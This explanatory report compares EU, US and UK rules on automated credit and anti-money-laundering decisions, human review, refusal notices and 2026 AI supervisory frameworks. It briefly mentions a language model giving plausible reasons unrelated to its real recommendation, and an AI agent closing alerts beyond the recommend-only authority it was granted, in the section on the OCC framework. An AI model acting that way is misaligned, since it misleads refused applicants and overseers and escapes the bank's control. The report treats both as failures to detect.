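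None of this is law yet. The Council can start talks only after the European Parliament adopts its position, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November. In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier parliamentary draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In March, EU leaders called for agreement on all the simplification packages before the end of 2026, though Lewis Silkin gives their aim as the end of 2027.

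### Does the right to a person improve decisions?

The best argument for these rights is that a refused customer often has information the software lacks. He may know that he has changed jobs, or that a debt on his file belongs to his brother. His complaint may be the only way the lender learns of the mistake.

Giving customers a right to a review on request also costs much less than reviewing every case. Suppose software refuses 10,000 applicants, 300 of them because of a factual error, and correcting each error would be worth £400 to the lender. At £40 a review, checking all 10,000 would cost £400,000 and recover £120,000. If 500 applicants ask for a review, including 100 of the 300, the reviews cost £20,000 and recover £40,000. Those 100 customers also gain, since they get loans they can afford.

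Critics object that human review slows credit without improving it, and the evidence partly supports them. In the experiment on American car loans described earlier, the software made better decisions than underwriters on risky and complex applications. An underwriter who rereads the same file may confirm the refusal several days later, or replace a sound decision with a worse one. Human review also does not reliably prevent discrimination, since professionals given biased recommendations adopted some of the bias.

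If a lender responds to the law by sending every refusal to staff, even applicants who don't complain wait days for an answer they would have had in seconds. The money-laundering rule is the most likely to cause this because it applies without a customer's request.

These objections apply mostly to reviews that add no evidence. A lender can avoid much of the waste by first explaining the refusal, then asking the applicant what is wrong with it, and giving the reviewer the applicant's answer and the power to act on it. The consumer credit rules come closest to this approach because they provide for an explanation, a chance to reply and a fresh look at the decision.

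A right that depends on a request doesn't help people who never make one. In the example, 200 of the 300 applicants with errors never ask, perhaps because they don't understand the notice or have already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender can reach some of them if it records why each reviewer reversed a refusal. If 30 of the 100 corrected cases involve payslips from one hospital, the lender can fix the software that reads them and reopen the other applications from that hospital's staff.

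## Who must answer for the decision: United States rules and named officers

US federal law gives loan applicants no general right to have a person make the decision or review a refusal. A lender may let software decide alone if its decisions meet the same legal tests as an underwriter's. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets applicants see and dispute the credit records behind a refusal. In fraud and compliance work, the law mostly holds the bank responsible for what its software does, and sometimes requires the bank to name an officer.

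### Reasons for refusing credit

Under Regulation B, which implements ECOA, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or a qualifying score.

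Suppose the hospital porter lived in Ohio, and a bank there refused him a car loan mainly because he had been in his job for only five weeks.

| Reason in the notice | Is it adequate? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending criteria" | No, it gives no specific reason |
| "Your credit score was too low" | No, it doesn't identify what lowered the score |
| "Insufficient income" | No, it is specific but wrong |
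| "Length of employment" | Yes |

Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can leave out the bank's six-month rule and the start date it used. If the software had misread that date, the porter might not notice. A European lender would have to explain how it applied its procedure to his data, which would give him a better chance of spotting the mistake.

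The lender must give the real reason even if it looks odd to the applicant. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. It also describes an acceptable way to find the main reasons behind a points-based score, which is to compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average among people who scored at or just above the cutoff. The points below are invented.

| Fact | Porter's points | Average near the cutoff | Difference |
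|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 45 | −35 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Income | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| Existing debts | 60 | 55 | +5 |

The notice should list his time in the job first and his short credit history second. Ranking the reasons is harder with a gradient-boosted model, which has no fixed number of points for each fact. The lender has to estimate each fact's contribution with a method such as SHAP, and two methods can rank the facts differently. A language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its recommendation, so its explanation doesn't prove why the lender refused someone.

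The commentary also covers the referral band, which it calls a "gray band". If the software refuses an applicant because of his score, the reasons the lender gives must come from the score. If the software refers him to an underwriter and she refuses him, the reasons must come from both the score and her review. If a fixed rule caused the refusal, the lender must disclose the factor in that rule. A lender therefore needs a record of what the model and the underwriter each relied on. Earnest's staff could not reliably meet this standard because they sometimes had to guess why a model had refused someone.

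If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice. This notice must include the credit bureau's name, any score the lender used, and the applicant's rights to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. The bureau must normally investigate a dispute within 30 days. But neither statute requires the lender to reconsider the loan after a correction, so the applicant may have to apply again.

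The CFPB issued guidance in September 2023 on lenders' use of AI in credit denials, according to FedScoop's *CFPB urged by consumer groups to take action*. The guidance interpreted Regulation B, but the duty to give specific reasons for a denial comes from ECOA and the regulation itself. Lenders therefore owe applicants those reasons whether or not the bureau keeps its guidance in place.

### The end of the "effects test"

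In 2024 two consumer groups asked the CFPB to go further and explain when lenders must look for less discriminatory algorithms, according to FedScoop. Instead, under new leadership, the bureau issued a rule on 22 April 2026 that removes disparate-impact liability from Regulation B.

A policy has a disparate impact when it applies the same standard to everyone but harms one group more than another. Earnest's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college is an example, because it was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants. Under the "effects test", a lender could be liable for such a policy even if it did not intend to discriminate, unless the lender had a good business reason for the policy and no less harmful way to achieve the same end.

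The amended regulation states that ECOA does not provide for this test. Its commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or harm a group, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. A lender whose model happens to find such a proxy in its data would be much harder to hold liable under that wording.

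The CFPB argues that ECOA neither mentions disparate impact nor contains the kind of language courts have read as covering it in other laws. The CFPB's opponents reply that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court has read similar words in employment law as covering disparate impact. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for bias, so they also have a commercial interest in the old rule.

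The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and remain in force. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit, filed in Washington in May, did not ask the court to suspend the amendments, and that the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October.

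The change matters for oversight because finding out whether a model refuses one group more often requires comparing results across applicants, and lenders now have less reason under federal law to make that comparison. They still have some reason to do so, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. States can also apply their own laws, as Massachusetts did with Earnest, and a court may yet restore the old rule.

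### Suspicious activity reports in the United States

When a reviewer suspects money laundering, an American bank must normally file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may require one. It has another 30 days if it can't identify a suspect, and must telephone the authorities at once if the matter is urgent. Under the federal examination manual, the period begins when the bank knows, or has reason to suspect, that the activity meets the reporting test, not when an automatic alert appears.

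If an investigator concludes on 1 March that the café owner in the earlier example may be evading the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, the suspicious activity report is due by 31 March. If the alert sat unread for two months beforehand, the bank might still meet this deadline, but the police would get the information two months later than necessary. Examiners therefore expect banks to review alerts promptly.

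The law makes the bank responsible for reporting. The bank must also designate at least one person to manage day-to-day compliance, and its board must approve a written programme. This officer doesn't have to decide each case personally. Investigators or a committee often do, and no general rule requires a person to read every alert that the software closes. If the bank misses something it should have reported, it can't excuse itself by blaming the software.

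Regulators may change the programme requirements. The OCC's list of 2026 bulletins includes a proposed rule on anti-money-laundering programmes dated 7 April, but no final version up to 13 November, so the existing requirements still applied then. The list also includes a joint statement of 2 September on keeping these reports confidential when banks communicate with customers.

### Britain's nominated officer

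British law makes the decision to report much more personal. Most firms covered by the money-laundering rules must appoint a nominated officer, usually called the money laundering reporting officer. An employee who suspects money laundering reports it to that officer. Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, the officer must consider the report alongside the relevant information available to the firm and decide whether it gives grounds for suspicion.

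| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report to the authorities | The bank | The nominated officer, once an employee's report gives grounds for suspicion |
| Minimum amount | Generally $5,000 for banks | None |
| Deadline | 30 days, or 60 if there is no known suspect | As soon as practicable |
| Who must consider the case | The rules don't specify a person | The nominated officer |
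| Personal penalty | Civil or criminal penalties for wilful violations | Up to five years in prison for failing to report |

Software can collect the transactions and draft a summary for the officer, but it can't take over this decision. Naming a decision-maker doesn't guarantee careful review, however. If a bank's staff send the officer 45 reports a day, she has less than 11 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, so she depends heavily on how well her team has prepared them.

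The threat of prison can also distort the nominated officer's judgement. Because she risks prosecution for failing to report a real suspicion but the law protects her if a reported suspicion turns out to be wrong, her safest course is to report doubtful cases. This leaves the police with more reports to sort. Her duty to consider a case begins only when someone brings it to her. Starling's sanctions software raised no alerts for most people on the sanctions list, so a nominated officer could not consider matches with them.

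### What is law and what is custom

Many decisions that staff make today are theirs because firms choose to keep them there.

| Decision | What the law requires | What firms often do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an American's loan application | Specific reasons, but no human decision | Send doubtful or large loans to an underwriter |
| Release a flagged payment in the United States | No general requirement for human review | Have an analyst check before releasing it |
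| Reject an American's claim that a payment was unauthorised | An investigation and a reasonable basis under Regulation E | Give difficult claims to an investigator |
| File an American suspicious activity report | A report from the bank and a designated compliance officer | Have an investigator write it and a senior colleague approve it |
| Act on an employee's suspicion in Britain | Consideration by the nominated officer | Have a team prepare the file |
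| Waive a lender's own job-length rule | No general requirement for a person | Reserve it for a manager |

No general federal rule stops an American lender from automating its last few loan decisions. Where human review is only a custom, a firm can drop it when software becomes cheaper or better. The lender can still break the law if the software discriminates or if nobody can work out why it refused someone. European law leaves less to custom because it gives customers rights to human intervention after many automated decisions.

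### The April 2026 guidance on models

Banking supervisors also look at how a bank builds and tests its models. From 2011, American regulators asked banks to have their models tested, and the models' assumptions challenged, by qualified people who had not built them. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced that guidance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still covers testing before use, monitoring afterwards and the division of responsibilities. To monitor a credit model, for example, a bank might compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

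The new guidance is lighter. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. It described the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and match examinations to risk (OCC (2026)).

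The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would therefore cover an ordinary credit score but probably not Bank of America's fraud filter, which rejected claims that met any one of three indicators and did far more damage than many statistical models.

In April the three agencies said they planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had left out. By mid-2026, every routine examination by the OCC or the Federal Reserve included some discussion of AI, according to a Reuters report that Tolomia (2026) cites. The agencies were mainly gathering facts and did not prescribe particular practices.

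### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed generative AI and agents in *Super Intelligence* (2026), which it issued on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, following an executive order that autumn. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and says a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

The OCC's framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a system could do. By this measure, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for examiners to weigh: a decision's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its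 data, whether anyone can explain its output, and where the system came from.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the four illustrative tiers.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly on its own; hard to reverse; high impact | Real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, autonomous payments |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions; a human-on-the-loop | AI-assisted underwriting, decisions on money-laundering alerts, messages an agent sends to customers |
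| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions; a mandatory human-in-the-loop; reversible | Document summaries for credit memos |
| 4: Low | Takes no direct action, sees no customer or financial data and stays under full human control | General questions from employees |

A bank can make a system look less risky by adding a reviewer. If an agent recommends whether to approve each loan and an employee confirms 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each. The agent then makes most of the decisions, even though a person formally approves every loan.

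The OCC's framework warns against reducing human roles to "a nominal click", as Crowell & Moring report. A reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or stop an action, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Oversight can be ineffective when reviewers have too many approvals to handle or too little time to intervene. These conditions match the weaknesses that research on reviewers has found, but the framework sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

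It also treats an agent that exceeds its authority as a possible control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If a bank allows an agent only to recommend closing alerts and the agent closes them itself, the bank has a problem even if every customer was innocent. To detect this, the bank must be able to compare what the agent did with what it had permission to do.

The framework doesn't bind banks. The OCC doesn't expect them to use it to assess their own systems, and departing from it is not in itself a violation. Under new OCC and FDIC standards in force since 2 November, examiners can issue a formal finding, called a matter requiring attention, only for a breach of banking or related law or an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk, according to Crowell & Moring. If an AI agent wrongly refuses 300 small loans, the lost interest may be far too small to meet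 the financial test. But if the bank also sent those applicants false reasons, it would have broken Regulation B, and the examiner would have grounds for a finding.

### Is non-binding guidance enough?

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that the framework fails to address AI that rejects creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Better Markets has also called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI.

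The first objection is partly right. The framework considers whether a bank can trace an output to a reason good enough for a refusal notice, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). But this is one factor in ranking a system's risk, and a poor result doesn't bar the bank from using the system. Regulation B already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Better Markets' proposed audits would go further, because a correct reason for one refusal doesn't show whether the model wrongly refuses thousands of other people.

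On the other two points, the details in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) support a weaker version of the criticism. The framework mentions boards and senior managers, but only says that they "may" set an appetite for AI risk and identify accountable executives. It also says that banks needn't define a separate appetite for AI risk. The two passages don't contradict each other, but the framework gives boards no clear instruction.

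In October 2025 the American Bankers Association said that existing requirements already covered nearly all the risks of AI, including unfair lending and cyberattacks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). The association asked for updated guidance on models, voluntary standards for suppliers and federal action to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Flexible guidance suits a technology that changes every few months, because a rule that prescribed one way to test an agent could force banks to keep using a poor test.

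But the association cited the model risk guidance as its example of existing oversight. Six months later, regulators replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI and agents, and they will not criticize those who ignore it. The argument that existing rules are sufficient is therefore strongest where a binding law applies, as with the duty to give reasons, and weaker for testing and monitoring.

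It is also unclear who inside a bank answers for an AI agent. An opinion article in American Banker asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes, rather than a committee or department. A bank still needs to name someone when a supplier builds or runs the system, because the bank generally remains accountable. The supplier may in turn rely on a model from another company with which the bank has no contract.

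### What state examiners will ask

The OCC supervises only part of the industry. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). That figure is a share of the number of banks, not of the money they hold. States also supervise many lenders that aren't banks.

On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents these agencies, released its own AI framework. It gives examiners opening questions, a list of documents to request and an optional worksheet for ranking each use of AI by risk, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*. For lenders that aren't banks, the framework adds material on suppliers, models and consumer protection. An examiner might start by asking a lender for a list of its AI tools, then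 look more closely at one that influences credit decisions.

This framework is also discretionary, and each state decides how much of it to use. Alabama plans to include it in scheduled examinations from 2027, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*. Some states have issued their own guidance. Michigan expects the financial firms it regulates to have a written AI programme and to avoid inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory decisions, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). A lender that operates in several states may therefore face different questions about the same software.

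### Why keep a person responsible?

The main reason to name an officer is accountability. Software can't be fined or dismissed, and a large bank can spread a decision across so many teams that nobody feels responsible for it. At TD Bank, the executive in charge of compliance hadn't read reports carefully and assumed that colleagues were receiving them. Naming one person makes such assumptions less likely, but only if that person can get the information and stop the system. Otherwise the bank has someone to blame but doesn't reduce errors. The officer doesn't need to review every case. The manager of a credit model, for example, can answer for its results by testing it and acting on what the tests show.

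To contest a decision, customers need someone who can change it. American law is weak here, because applicants can learn why a lender refused them and correct their credit reports, but neither step gives them a right to have the lender reconsider. The explanation can come from software, which can calculate the main reasons for a refusal more consistently than an employee choosing from a menu. Staff can check a sample to see whether those reasons are true.

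The case for human judgement before a decision takes effect is stronger when the decision is secret. A bank must hide a suspicious activity report from the customer, so she can't contest it, and the bank itself has to correct any mistake before it files the report. This supports Britain's requirement that an officer consider each suspicion, despite the risk that the officer will report too much.

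The same reasoning applies when a mistake is hard to undo. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan can often approve it the next day, but a bank that releases a fraudulent transfer may never recover the money. A bank can lift an account freeze, but that won't return the home a customer lost because she couldn't pay rent. Where nobody has time to step in first, as with card payments, the person responsible has to set limits in advance and be able to change them as soon as they start to do harm.
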